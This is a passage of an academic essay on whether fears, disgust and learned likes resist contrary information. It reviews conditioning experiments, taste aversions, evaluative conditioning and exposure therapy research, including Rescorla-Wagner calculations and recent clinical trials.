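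Words can also reduce fear of snakes. Eifert (1984) first paired pictures of snakes with shocks, then showed the pictures 20 times without shocks while participants silently repeated statements about the snakes. Mertens and colleagues report that skin conductance fell in people who repeated pleasant statements, such as that the pretty snake was lying peacefully in the sun, but not in people who repeated unpleasant ones. Brandt would have expected repeated, vivid reminders to have this kind of effect. But the pleasant statements gave no evidence about shocks, so the experiment supports the suspicion that repetition can reduce fear without the relevant facts.

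Resistance to information also does not extend to everything that might have threatened our ancestors. Rowles and colleagues paired shocks with angry or happy faces. Among students who heard no announcement, the response to the angry face outlasted the response to the happy one. When the experimenter announced the end of the shocks and left the electrode off, both responses disappeared. The researchers had excluded three people who did not believe the announcement. Luck and Lipp report similar results for faces of another race and for pictures of pointed guns. Snakes and spiders are therefore the only cues for which responses have repeatedly persisted after people were told the shocks were over.

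### How large the effect is

Many more experiments have tested the claim that prepared fears are slow to extinguish when the shocks simply stop. In 2018, Åhs and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of skin conductance responses to snakes and spiders. Only 10 of the 27 tests in their table were statistically significant, and the reviewers concluded that the effect replicates poorly.

Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, objects that counting significant results is misleading when studies are small, because they often miss real effects. He looked at the distribution of the significant p-values. If there were no real effect, they would be spread evenly below the usual threshold of 0.05, whereas a real effect produces a surplus of very low values. He found such a surplus, so selective publication cannot fully explain the positive results.

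But the effect he estimated was small. After allowing for the other factors in the analysis, the kind of picture accounted for about 3.5 per cent of the variation in people's responses. Without the studies from Öhman's group, the figure fell to 1.2 per cent. Detecting an effect that small would usually take 100 to 230 participants, but the median study had 54. He also notes that Hugdahl and Öhman never directly tested whether responses to the animals outlasted responses to the shapes, because their data violated the assumptions of the test.

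Pooled figures from Cook, Hodes and Lang, which Öhman and Mineka quote, illustrate how small the effect is. People were shown a snake and a spider, one of which signalled a shock, or a loud noise with a vibration. After the shocks or noises stopped, people still responded to 43 per cent of the showings of the animal that had signalled them, and to 36 per cent of those of the other animal. When harmless things were shown instead, the figures were 27 and 25 per cent.

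Seligman's claim about learning has held up better than his claim about reasoning. Besides the higher learning rate that Atlas and Phelps found, Öhman and Mineka describe experiments in which monkeys with no previous experience of snakes watched videos of other monkeys behaving fearfully. They learned to fear toy snakes and toy crocodiles more quickly than flowers or a toy rabbit, and the fear lasted longer. Information probably removes most of a newly learned fear of a snake picture but sometimes leaves a little behind. The remaining fear is some evidence for a recalcitrant fear, but it is too small and inconsistent to establish that the fear is closed off from what people know. Del Giudice himself thinks preparedness may be too weak to explain how phobias arise. However, an experiment with students and photographs may underestimate how much fear remains in someone who has been terrified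 of snakes since childhood.

### Taste aversions

Taste aversions are a much stronger example of selective learning. *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse* traces the study of these aversions partly to wartime attempts to poison rats. Rats that had survived a poisoned bait refused to eat it again, but when Rzóska put the same poison in a new food, they ate it readily, apparently because they had associated their illness with the original food.

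Garcia and Koelling (1966) established that not every cue will do. They gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a clicking noise at each lick. Some of the rats then became ill, from radiation or a drug, while others received shocks. The rats that had been ill later avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, and the rats that had received shocks did the opposite. Animals can learn a taste aversion from one bout of illness, even if it begins hours after the meal, whereas in most of the fear experiments the shock follows within seconds. (Researchers also exploit this to make a food worthless to an animal and see whether it will still work for it.)

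People acquire such aversions too, and chemotherapy provides an unusual test because doctors know what caused the nausea. In 1978 Ilene Bernstein reported an experiment with children being treated for cancer. According to the systematic review *The influence of pediatric cancer treatment on taste perception and food hedonics*, the children ate an unusual flavour of ice cream once, 15 to 60 minutes before receiving drugs that upset the stomach and gut. When they were offered it again two to four weeks later, they liked it significantly less than children who had not eaten it before or whose treatment did not upset the stomach and gut.

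The same review describes a study of ordinary foods that children had eaten four or five hours before treatment. A week later, 62.5 per cent of those whose drugs upset the stomach and gut had developed aversions, compared with 35.4 per cent of those on other drugs. Because aversions were also common in the comparison group, they can't all be attributed to drug-induced nausea.

The comparison of preferences shows that the children learned the aversion, but not what they thought had made them ill. An older child who had been warned about the side effects probably blamed the drug. A younger one may well have blamed the ice cream, in which case her aversion agreed with her beliefs. Even a child who blamed the drug may have suspected that the ice cream made matters worse. The experiment therefore does not establish that any child's aversion was recalcitrant.

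According to *Incidence and impact of food aversions among patients with cancer*, several researchers gave patients a novel food as a "scapegoat" within an hour before chemotherapy, and found that the patients developed an aversion only to that food. The patients were adult outpatients who almost certainly knew that they were receiving a drug that causes nausea, so knowing about the drug does not seem to prevent the aversion. But again, a patient could know that the drug causes nausea and still believe that the food played a part.

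Suppose a patient is certain that the ice cream she ate did not make her ill. Her belief contradicts any fear that eating it will make her ill, but it does not contradict a dislike of the taste. If the ice cream now tastes disgusting to her, she has a good reason to avoid it, whatever caused the change. Her aversion would then be a case of plain persistence, the survival of a like or dislike that no known fact contradicts. It would still be informative about how learning works, because her liking would have changed with the order of events, regardless of what she believed about their causes.

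### Disgust at harmless things

Experiments on disgust give researchers much more control over what people believe. In *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986) argued that educated Americans react to disgusting and dangerous things according to two principles that anthropologists had described in traditional cultures. The first is the law of contagion, that things which have been in contact go on influencing each other, and the second is the law of similarity, that a thing shares the properties of whatever it resembles. So people are reluctant to drink juice that a sterilised cockroach has touched, or to eat fudge in the shape of dog faeces.

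*Head versus heart* (Rozin, Grant and colleagues, 2007) describes the procedure that gives the clearest evidence. Participants watched an experimenter pour sugar from a commercial package into two clean bottles, then chose which bottle to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide, poison". Most were then more reluctant to drink sugar water made from the bottle they had labelled as poison.

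The participants almost certainly believed the label was false, since they had seen the sugar come out of its package and had chosen where to put the label themselves. The cockroach is a weaker case, because someone might doubt that sterilisation had worked. Drinking water recovered from sewage is also a weaker case. *Psychological aspects of the rejection of recycled water* (Rozin, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) reports two surveys, one of more than 2,000 Americans, and attributes the public's resistance largely to psychology, but a person can reasonably wonder whether a treatment plant ever breaks down.

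The finding that most people were more reluctant does not show how reluctant they were. Both glasses contained the same drink, so even slight unease would be enough to make one less attractive. It is hardly irrational for a participant to choose the other glass when doing so avoids the unease without giving anything up.

In a follow-up, *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives*, Rozin and his colleagues found some reluctance even when the sugar's label truthfully read "not sodium cyanide" or "not poison". This suggests that people were reacting more to the unpleasant word than to any thought that they might be poisoned. If so, their reluctance resembles a dislike of an ugly label, and the fact that the bottle contains sugar does not straightforwardly contradict it.

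However, in *Head versus heart*, Rozin and colleagues report that people in such studies often laugh at themselves or almost apologise, and that most know their reactions have no scientific justification. Someone who sees no reason to avoid the drink but would still rather not touch it comes close to Grzankowski's description of wanting something in which one sees nothing good. The belief is more secure here than in the other cases considered so far, although the feeling may be slight.

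The researchers also used questionnaires to give students and people waiting for jury service in Philadelphia the same imaginary situations. Some rated how they would feel, and others stated how much they would pay to avoid the contact. People were substantially less likely to acknowledge a magical reaction when they answered in money. Rozin and colleagues conclude that thinking about money shifts people from feeling towards reasoning. Another possibility is that the feeling stays the same but people do not think it worth paying to avoid.

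## Learned likes and dislikes

Rozin's participants were reluctant to drink sugar water because of its label, although they knew what was in the bottle. Many likes and dislikes form in a similar way, when a thing is paired with something pleasant or unpleasant. Psychologists call this evaluative conditioning. Some have claimed that these likes and dislikes do not fade when the pairing stops. If so, extinction, one of the processes on which Brandt based his prediction, would not weaken them.

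### A typical experiment

The claim draws heavily on Baeyens, Crombez and colleagues (1988), *Once in contact always in contact*. They asked 32 students at the University of Leuven to rate photographs of faces from −100 (very disliked) to +100 (very liked). From each student's ratings, they picked the three most liked faces, the three least liked, and several roughly neutral ones. They then showed the student each neutral face for one second, always followed by the same partner face. The partner was a liked face for three of the neutral faces, a disliked face for three, and another neutral face for three. Each pair appeared ten times. To disguise the purpose, the researchers attached electrodes to the students' fingers and told them the study was about diagnosing depression.

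After the pairings, the students rated the neutral faces that had preceded liked faces 30.5 points higher than those that had preceded disliked ones. They then saw each neutral face another five or ten times on its own and rated the faces a third time. The gap was 29.1 points. When 31 of the students returned two months later, it was 28.9.

About 8 points of this gap existed before the pairings, because when a student had too few exactly neutral faces, the researchers paired slightly liked faces with liked ones and slightly disliked faces with disliked ones. The learned difference was therefore about 22 points, and extinction removed between one and two of those points.

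The students mostly did not notice that their feelings had changed. Two months later, they said they felt the same as before about 76 per cent of the faces that had preceded liked ones, yet they now rated those faces about 13 points higher than at the beginning. Nobody who did report a change attributed it to the pairings. The students therefore lacked the belief most likely to undermine the liking, that they liked a face only because of the one that used to come after it. Brandt's test would require them to know this and to remind themselves of it repeatedly, so their likings persisted without being put to that test.

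### How large the effect is and whether it fades

*Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010) combined 214 studies. On average, pairing changed liking by 0.52 of a standard deviation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.58), which psychologists would usually call a medium-sized effect. The effect was smaller when measured after extinction than straight after the pairings. Likings therefore seem to fade somewhat after all, and Baeyens and Crombez were among the paper's co-authors.

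The meta-analysis also found larger effects when people were more aware of which things had been paired. In the 1988 experiment, awareness had made no difference (the correlation was 0.03). Hofmann's results weaken the two findings that Baeyens and De Houwer (1995) named as critical for the view that people learn likings differently from how they learn what to expect. Those findings were that likings do not extinguish and that people can acquire them without noticing the pairings.

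A later meta-analysis, *Evaluative conditioning interventions*, covers attempts to change people's attitudes and behaviour through pairing. Across 505 results from 23,845 participants, the average effect was only 0.21, and there was some evidence that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. The lower figure may mean that pairing changes attitudes of practical importance less than it changes opinions of an unfamiliar face.

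In studies that use shocks, researchers can compare what people expect with what they like. *Resistance to extinction in evaluative conditioning* reports two experiments in which the learned skin conductance response disappeared during extinction but the dislike of the cue did not diminish. The researchers measured dislike with affective priming, a task in which a picture appears briefly before a word and people classify the word as pleasant or unpleasant as fast as they can. A disliked picture makes them quicker to classify unpleasant words and slower to classify pleasant ones, so researchers can detect a dislike without asking about it.

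Dislike did fade in other experiments. In *Contingency Awareness Shapes Acquisition and Extinction of Emotional Responses*, an experiment on pain-related fear, participants came to find the cue much less unpleasant during extinction. In the experiment by Wendt and colleagues, the students' dislike of the face that had been paired with shocks also eased during extinction, though only modestly. Likings that people acquire through the results of their own actions respond just as inconsistently. *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning* reports seven experiments that tested whether such likings change after extinction or after counterconditioning, which pairs the cue with an outcome of the opposite kind. The procedures changed the likings in some experiments but not in others, and occasionally strengthened them.

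De Houwer (2007), in *A Conceptual and Theoretical Analysis of Evaluative Conditioning*, suggests that results conflict because different processes produce the change in liking on different occasions. People may dislike a cue for pain partly because it predicts pain. That part of the dislike resembles an instrumental desire, and it should disappear once the cue no longer predicts pain. A student who dislikes a face because it used to precede an ugly one may not dislike it for what it predicts, so her dislike may persist when the ugly face stops appearing. This would explain why the dislike faded in the pain experiment but not in the Leuven one, though it would not explain the experiments in which priming revealed an undiminished dislike of a cue for shocks.

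### Why a liking might outlast the pairings

According to Baeyens and colleagues, extinction works by proving an expectation wrong, but liking a face involves no expectation about what will follow it. Seeing the face alone therefore produces no prediction error, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule requires for learning.

Another possibility is that people rate a cue by combining everything that has happened with it, but base their expectations on what has happened lately. Someone who has had ten bad meals at a restaurant and then walked past it ten times will probably still say that she dislikes it. If people average over every showing and count each showing of the cue alone as neutral, ten pairings followed by five showings alone should reduce the learned difference in ratings by a third, and ten showings alone should halve it. The difference fell by about 6 per cent in the Leuven experiment,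 which rules out a simple average. If people keep a running total instead, neutral showings add nothing and the rating does not change.

Priming is a better way to separate the two explanations, because it does not require people to sum anything up. If the dislike persists only in considered ratings, it should be absent from priming after extinction. But in the two experiments with shocks, it was priming that still showed the dislike.

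Ratings may also persist because people want to seem consistent. Baeyens and colleagues worried about this because their students gave the second and third ratings only 15 to 20 minutes apart and might have remembered their earlier answers. They therefore tested the students again after two months, when such precise recall was unlikely.

Gawronski, Gast and De Houwer (2015), in *Is evaluative conditioning really resistant to extinction?*, tested the effect of repeated ratings in three experiments with 784 participants. Some participants rated the cues straight after the pairings and again after extinction, while others rated them only after extinction. Extinction reduced the learned difference in ratings only among those who had also rated the cues before extinction. It did not reduce the priming effect in either group. Repeating the ratings therefore made likings seem to fade when they had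 not, which is the opposite of the distortion Baeyens and colleagues had feared.

Gawronski and colleagues conclude that extinction changes how people express their judgement of a cue without changing their underlying evaluation of it. If they are right, some of the decline in Hofmann's meta-analysis may also be a change in how people expressed their judgement. But the Leuven students had also rated the faces after the pairings, so their ratings should have fallen too. The experiment may have been too small to detect this, because a change of less than about 6.6 points for any one type of face would not have been statistically significant. Gawronski and colleagues' conclusion also depends on priming being sensitive enough to detect a decline, and it may not be, because it sometimes fails to detect a newly learned dislike.

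### Facts about the thing itself

People who have learned to dislike a cue that was paired with shocks usually still dislike it after being told that no more shocks will come. Luck and Lipp (2017), in *Verbal instructions targeting valence alter negative conditional stimulus evaluations*, suspected that facts about the cue itself would change the dislike more than facts about the shocks. In their first experiment, 32 students saw photographs of two men with neutral expressions. A shock followed one man's face all eight times it appeared and never followed the other's. The students turned a dial to rate how pleasant they found each face while it was on the screen.

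The experimenter then paused to tell the students about the two men. Half of the students heard that the man whose face had come with shocks did charitable work, such as volunteering at a children's hospital, and that the other was in prison for a violent crime or for arson. The rest heard dull facts about both men, such as how long they took to drive home from work. The experimenter said nothing about the shocks and left the electrode on.

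The students who had heard about the charitable work and the crime immediately preferred the man whose face had come with shocks. They still preferred him after eight more showings without shocks, after three unannounced shocks, and on a questionnaire completed in another room. But much of the initial reversal came from a new dislike of the criminal, and at that point the students did not rate the charitable man significantly higher than the comparison group did. Dull facts also seem to have helped a little, perhaps because a man with a name and a job is less forbidding than an anonymous face.

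The second experiment, with 34 students, is therefore more informative. Everyone heard a neutral description of the safe man, whose face had never come with shocks, and only the description of the man whose face had come with shocks varied. Students who heard good things about that man still found him slightly unpleasant, but they immediately stopped preferring the safe man. Those who heard bad things about him disliked him more than before.

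Their skin conductance still rose more for him than for the safe man. They no longer disliked him more, but they still responded to him as a possible signal for a shock, which was reasonable because nobody had told them the shocks were over. People who are told this show the reverse pattern, in that they stop anticipating the shock but still dislike the cue. The first experiment fits this contrast less well, because the early part of the skin conductance response no longer differed between the two men after the students heard about them. Luck and Lipp suggest that those students may have expected the shocks to move to the criminal.

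Participants can easily adjust ratings of this kind. A student who has just heard that a man raises money for the homeless knows she is supposed to like him, whether or not she does. Luck and Lipp included a priming task in the first experiment, but it detected no learned dislike even in the comparison group, so it could not show whether the ratings reflected what participants felt.

Studies of first impressions provide better evidence on this point. Psychologists distinguish people's stated opinions from their implicit evaluations, which researchers infer from fast responses in tasks like priming. According to earlier research that Mann (2019) reviews, people readily set aside a first impression in their stated opinions, but it can linger in their implicit evaluations. But *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?* (Mann and Ferguson, 2015) reports seven experiments in which participants completely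 reversed their implicit evaluation of a stranger after learning something that changed the meaning of what they already knew about him. For instance, someone who hears that a man smashed a neighbour's window may think badly of him until she learns that the house was on fire.

New information had a much weaker effect when it did not prompt people to reinterpret the earlier facts, as SPSP's *Can we undo our first impressions* explains. This makes it unlikely that participants simply responded to the last pleasant fact they heard. But reinterpretation may not be the only way to change an implicit evaluation. Cone and Ferguson (2014), in *He Did What?*, found that a single fact could reverse one if people thought it revealed a person's true nature. For example, people's good impression of a man reversed when they learned he had been convicted of child molestation.

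### What a thing predicts and what it is like

These results support a distinction between information about what a thing predicts, such as whether a shock will follow a face, and information about what the thing is like, such as whether the man in the photograph is kind. The first kind mostly changes what people expect, and the second changes how much they like the thing. So if people still dislike the man after an announcement about shocks, they are not holding on to the dislike despite evidence against it, because the announcement gave them no information about what he is like.

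The students must have known all along that the man in the photograph had nothing to do with the shocks. If they disliked him because they somehow blamed him, their dislike conflicted with this knowledge and was recalcitrant, but if they merely found his face unpleasant to look at, there was no conflict. We can't determine which was the case from a rating of pleasantness.

The two kinds of information also overlap, because what a person is like helps predict what he will do. Korkmaz and Ferguson (2022), in *Reinterpreting Negative Behaviors*, described a man who had harmed one person to save another. Learning his reason reversed participants' implicit evaluations of him, but they still associated him with threat. This may have been reasonable, since a man who has hurt someone for a good reason is still capable of hurting people.

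Reinterpretation is possible only when an impression rests on information whose meaning can change, as it did for Mann and Ferguson's participants. The Leuven students liked a face because of the picture that came after it, and no further fact about that sequence would show that they had misunderstood the face. New facts about the person might well change the liking, as they did for Luck and Lipp's students, but they would do so by giving people another reason to like or dislike him rather than by exposing a mistake.

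Leftover dislike also matters in practice. In several studies that Luck and Lipp cite, fear returned more strongly after a new shock in people who still disliked the cue. Luck and Lipp therefore expected that hearing good things about the man would partly protect students from this return of fear. But in their second experiment, three unannounced shocks restored the difference in skin conductance whether students had heard good or bad things about him. With 17 students in each group, Luck and Lipp could easily have missed a modest benefit. They also point out that the shocks raised everyone's arousal, which may have hidden one.

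## Exposure therapy for phobias and other anxiety disorders

Most of the fears that announcements removed in the laboratory were less than an hour old. People who seek treatment for an anxiety disorder have often been afraid for ten years or more, and many already know that what they fear is unlikely to happen. The standard psychological treatment is exposure therapy, in which patients repeatedly face what they fear in safe conditions. Exposure goes further than Brandt's vivid reminders because patients, while afraid, find out for themselves what happens.

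*Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* describes several forms of exposure therapy. Patients can face what they fear in person, imagine it vividly, see it in virtual reality, or deliberately bring on a bodily sensation that frightens them.

### What happens in a session

Suppose a patient is terrified of spiders. She and her therapist rank situations by how much they frighten her, perhaps from looking at a photograph up to letting a spider walk over her hand. They choose one, such as putting her hand in a box with a house spider, and the therapist asks what she is most worried will happen. The therapist presses her for an outcome they could both observe, because nothing in the session could disprove an answer like "something terrible." She says the spider will run up her sleeve and she will faint.

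A patient who is afraid of spiders rates from 0 to 100 how likely she is to faint if she puts her hand in a box with a spider in it, then puts her hand in. If she feels safe only because the therapist is there, he may leave the room. Afterwards she says whether she fainted, how she knows, and what she learned, and rates how likely she would be to faint if she did it again. Later exercises involve other spiders and other places, and she does some of them at home.

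The patient is invented, but her session follows procedures from two studies. Pittig, Heinig and colleagues (2023) collected ratings like hers from hundreds of patients (*Change of Threat Expectancy as Mechanism of Exposure-Based Psychotherapy for Anxiety Disorders*). Kooistra, Schoorl and colleagues (2025) used the therapist's questions with people who had post-traumatic stress disorder (*Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD*).

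Exposure therapy helps many patients, but not all. According to APS Observer's *Exposure Therapy Challenges Patient Expectations*, just under half of those who receive exposure-based cognitive behavioural therapy have a clinically significant reduction in anxiety. Symptoms can also come back. Only 61 per cent of children treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder are still in remission seven to nine years later. Among adolescents treated for anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder or post-traumatic stress, between 20 and 50 per cent are still in remission after six years. Fear of a single thing can respond quickly to treatment. In *Long-term exposure therapy outcome in phobia*, de Vos, Lange and colleagues (2025) found that people were still less afraid of spiders a year after one session, although nothing measured beforehand predicted who would benefit.

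### Habituation and inhibitory learning

Psychologists disagree about why exposure works. The older account relies on habituation, the decline of a response to a repeated stimulus. Its best-known version is Foa and Kozak's emotional processing theory (1986). The theory holds that exposure works best when it arouses the patient's fear and the fear then subsides, both within a session and from one session to the next (Baker, Mystkowski and colleagues, 2010, *Does Habituation Matter?*). On this view, information that the threat is absent changes the original fear (*One-Session Versus Three-Sessions of Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy for Public Speaking Anxiety*).

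The newer account, inhibitory learning, comes from the psychologist Michelle Craske and her colleagues. They hold that exposure, like extinction in the laboratory, adds a second memory that inhibits the original one. Patients form this memory when something they expected does not happen, which clinicians call expectancy violation. Their fear need not subside during the session, as long as they learn that their expectation was wrong.

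Treanor and colleagues compared the two approaches in a randomised trial published in 2025, whose protocol is UCLA's *Optimizing Exposure Therapy for Anxiety Disorders (OptEx)*. The patients had social anxiety or panic disorder and attended nine weekly sessions. Rosenberg, Treanor and colleagues (2026) describe what each group did in *Positive and negative affect influence learning during exposure therapy*. Patients in the habituation group worked their way up a ranked list of fears. They repeated each exercise until their fear had halved or 45 minutes had passed, then did the same exercise at home. Patients in the other group rated how likely the feared outcome was, did an exercise designed to prove their expectation wrong, discussed what they had learned, and rated the likelihood again. At home they tested the same expectation in different situations.

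The two procedures overlap a good deal. A patient who stays with a spider until her fear has halved also learns that she didn't faint, and a patient who tests whether she will faint often becomes calmer. Improvement in both groups would therefore not show which account is right.

### The learning rule applied to exposure

The idea that patients learn from violated expectations comes from the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Suppose the patient with the box puts the probability of harm at 0.9 and has a learning rate of 0.3. No harm occurs, so λ is zero on every trial, and her expectation changes as follows:

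0.9 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.63

0.63 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.63) = 0.44

0.44 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.44) = 0.31

Each exposure removes 30 per cent of the expectation that remains. The first reduces it by 0.27 and the third by only 0.13, because by then she is less surprised. After ten exposures the expectation would be about 0.03.

The rule also explains why the therapist might leave the room. A cue that signals safety has a negative value, which lowers the summed expectation. If the spider has a value of 0.9 and the therapist's presence −0.5, the patient's expectation of harm is only 0.4. When no harm comes, the spider's value falls by 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12, to 0.78. She has learned less than half as much about the spider as she would have alone, and she will still be frightened when she finds one without the therapist there.

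But a patient whose expectation had fallen to 0.03 would have almost no fear left to return, so the rule fails to explain relapse after exposure, just as it fails to explain the return of fear in the laboratory. This is why Craske and her colleagues include the second memory in their explanation, and why they advise patients to practise in varied settings. Other researchers have tried to weaken the original memory itself, for instance by combining exposure with a drug in people with spider phobia.

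The rule also gives less support than it seems to for the advice to make violations as large as possible. A patient whose expectation of harm starts at 0.9 changes it more in one exposure than a patient who starts at 0.3, but she ends at 0.63 and the other patient ends at 0.21. If only the final expectation mattered, it would be better to start low. A large surprise helps only if it builds a stronger safety memory, one that can compete with the old fear when the fear would otherwise return, and that idea comes from the part of Craske's account that goes beyond the rule.

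### Tests with patients

Pittig and colleagues tested the account on 8,484 exposure exercises completed by 651 patients at eight German centres. The patients had panic disorder, agoraphobia, social anxiety disorder or at least two specific phobias, and had been ill for nearly 14 years on average. Before each exercise, they rated how likely the feared outcome was. Afterwards, they rated to what extent it had occurred and how likely it would be if they repeated the exercise.

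The researchers used these ratings to calculate three measures for each patient. Violation was the difference between what the patient expected and what happened, and averaged 32 points out of 100. Change was the difference between the likelihood ratings before and after the exercise, and averaged 21 points. The learning rate, the α of the Rescorla-Wagner rule, was the share of the violation that turned into change. It averaged 0.65, but a quarter of patients were below 0.5 and another quarter were above 0.83. With a learning rate of 0.65, an expectation of 0.9 falls to about 0.32 after one exercise, roughly as far as it falls after three exercises with a rate of 0.3.

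By the end of treatment, the 605 patients who completed the final assessment had much milder symptoms. Larger violations did not predict more improvement (standardised coefficients of 0.05 and 0.04, depending on how the researchers calculated violation), but patients whose expectations changed more did tend to improve more (0.24 and 0.19). The learning rate was the best predictor (0.36), and adding it to the analysis raised the explained share of the variation in improvement from 7 to 18 per cent.

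Violations may still be necessary, since someone whose expectation is never violated has nothing to correct, and patients with larger violations did tend to change more. Comparing patients is also a poor way to test whether a larger violation would help any one of them. Suppose one patient is certain that she will have a heart attack and another thinks the chance is even. If neither has one, the first patient's violation is twice as large, but she probably also has a more severe disorder. Pittig and colleagues adjusted for patients' initial expectations, but this may not remove the problem entirely.

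The findings for change and learning rate give more support to the idea that exposure works by informing people. But patients who were recovering for some other reason might have revised their expectations more readily. The researchers did not measure symptoms from session to session, so they could not tell whether symptoms or expectations improved first.

Patients' expectations of harm also remained high at the start of each new exercise, falling by only about one point per session. This was partly because therapists deliberately kept choosing situations that the patients still feared, but it also suggests that learning from one exercise carried over only partly to the next. The patients who continued to expect the most harm improved least.

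Some people learn little from being wrong, possibly because they explain away the experience that should have corrected them, which is called cognitive immunization. A patient may decide that the spider was unusually placid, or that she coped only because the therapist was nearby. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for patients who might be prone to this among 41 people in the inhibitory-learning group of the UCLA trial. When patients most strongly expected the feared outcome, they revised their expectations less if their moods were more negative than other patients' or less positive than usual for them. This evidence is preliminary because the group was small and the researchers had not registered the analysis in advance. They also did not observe anyone explaining an experience away, so immunization remains a conjecture here.

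Kooistra and colleagues randomly assigned 60 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder to one of two versions of a single 90-minute session, which differed in how much they emphasised disproving patients' expectations. In both versions, patients recounted their traumatic memory aloud. Patients in the expectancy version first said what they feared would happen as they recounted it, such as fainting, suffocating or losing control, and rated it as about 68 per cent likely on average. After each exercise they checked whether it had happened. Their expectations proved wrong in 81 of 88 exercises. Patients in the other version recounted the memory repeatedly for up to an hour, and the therapist did not ask what they expected.

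A week later, the researchers found no significant difference in symptoms between the groups. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 80, the expectancy group's score had fallen from 55.5 to 48.2 and the comparison group's from 54.9 to 49.3. The groups also did not differ in how much their hearts sped up, how much they sweated or how distressed they felt while listening to a recorded account of their trauma.

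Patients in the expectancy version did become less worried about what might happen when something reminded them of the trauma. Their average rating fell from 41.3 to 27.4 out of 100, while the other group's fell from 33.4 to 28.5. But they had been more worried to begin with, and unusually high scores tend to fall anyway. The study was too small to detect anything but large differences in symptoms, and one session may be too short for changed expectations to have much effect. The comparison group had also spent an hour discovering that they did not faint or suffocate, even if nobody pointed this out. The experiment therefore tests only whether it helps to point out a violation that patients in both groups experienced.

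A much larger comparison, *Traditional Exposure Therapy Versus the Inhibitory Learning Approach* (Nadel, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), also found little difference between the approaches. Among 1,328 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, the number who improved to a clinically significant degree did not differ significantly between habituation-based exposure and the inhibitory-learning version. Therapists also often argue with patients' beliefs before exposure, which should leave less of an expectation for the exposure to violate. *Cognitive Restructuring Before Exposure Therapy or Behavioral Experiments?* (Johnco, Norberg and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the timing matters.

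### Changing the size of the surprise

In *The Role of Expectancy Violation in Extinction Learning*, Gromer, Hildebrandt and Stegmann (2023) varied how strongly participants' expectations were violated, in an online experiment with 101 healthy volunteers. Participants watched a grey sphere grow or shrink to one of eight sizes. The chance of hearing a scream ranged from zero at the safest size to 80 per cent at the most dangerous. The researchers then stopped the screams and showed each participant 40 more spheres. Half the participants saw only the four more dangerous sizes, so the silence surprised them. The others saw only the four safer sizes, after which they did not much expect a scream.

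Immediately afterwards, participants who had seen the dangerous sizes rated them as less threatening than the other participants did. The next day, they expected a scream less than the others did at the two most dangerous sizes, but the groups no longer differed significantly in how threatening they found any particular size. Gromer and colleagues conclude that expectancy violation affects what people consciously expect, but that its effect on how they feel is unclear.

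In this experiment, one group had repeatedly seen the dangerous sizes without a scream, while the other had not seen those sizes since the screams stopped. The first group may therefore have expected fewer screams because they had more evidence about those sizes, rather than because they had been more surprised. The evidence that the effect on feeling was lost is also mixed, since the overall pattern of threat ratings across the eight sizes still differed between the groups on the second day. The researchers measured only ratings, so we do not know whether participants' bodies reacted differently.

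### Expecting to be afraid

Patients may expect fear itself as well as harm. Hilleke, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy*, studied 268 patients who had panic disorder with agoraphobia, a fear of places that are hard to leave. Before each exercise, such as taking a bus or visiting a supermarket, the patients predicted on a scale from 0 to 10 how intense their fear would become, and afterwards they rated how intense it had been.

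On the first bus ride, patients predicted an average fear of 7.7 and experienced 5.8. Of the 241 who gave both ratings, just over half overestimated their fear by more than a point, while 17 underestimated it by that much. As they repeated the exercises, both predicted and experienced fear fell by a little over a point, so the gap hardly narrowed. Patients whose predictions fell most had improved most at follow-up on every measure, but those whose predictions became more accurate did not improve more than others. Hilleke and colleagues conclude that exposure can reduce symptoms without correcting exaggerated predictions of fear, and they regard their results as support for habituation.

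Patients may have been learning from their mistakes even though the gap stayed constant, because the fear they experienced was falling along with their predictions. If experienced fear falls by half a point on each ride and a patient corrects 30 per cent of her error each time, her predictions will settle about 1.7 points too high and stay that far off for as long as her fear keeps falling at that rate. The link with improvement also partly reflects how symptoms were measured, because one of the questionnaires includes direct questions about anticipatory anxiety, which is much the same thing as predicted fear.

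A patient can know that buses are safe and still predict, without contradiction, that they will panic on one. That prediction may be largely right, as D'Arms and Jacobson noted of people who seem to be afraid of flying. Pittig's therapists therefore avoided testing the prediction "I will panic" and instead asked what would happen if the patient did panic. This makes the fear easier to test, but it may miss what some patients mind most. Kooistra and colleagues found that some of their patients struggled to identify their greatest fear, and they note that other patients fear the distress itself or something too far in the future to test in a session.

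### What a patient can learn when she already knows better

Many patients with spider phobias agree at the start of treatment that the spider they will be shown is harmless. If they are reporting their beliefs accurately, it is puzzling that showing them the spider helps.

One answer is that a patient may expect more danger just before an exposure exercise than she does when discussing her fear in the consulting room. Gromer and colleagues observe that patients with anxiety disorders usually know that their fears are irrational and that the feared event is improbable. Yet when patients in Pittig's study were asked just before an exercise, their answers implied that they put the probability of the feared outcome near 45 per cent, since their average violation of 32 points was about 71 per cent of what they had expected. A person may sincerely judge an event unlikely when it is remote and quite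 likely when she is about to test it. In that case her belief wavers, and her fear matches what she believes at the time. She still has to learn that her calmer judgement was correct.

This explanation is plausible, but these figures do not establish it. Pittig's patients rated their expectations before each exercise, and the study does not compare those ratings with what they had said about the danger when calmer. Some may have thought the outcome likely all along, particularly those with social anxiety, who could not check beforehand whether an audience would laugh at them.

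A patient's fear can also fit a false belief about how she will react. She may know that a house spider cannot hurt her, yet believe that she might faint, scream or lose control of herself if it ran up her arm. If she has avoided spiders since childhood, she has had no chance to find out. Exposure lets her learn how she reacts, which she could not learn from facts about spiders. Her fear looks recalcitrant if we consider only her belief that spiders are harmless, but it is consistent with her false belief about her own reaction.

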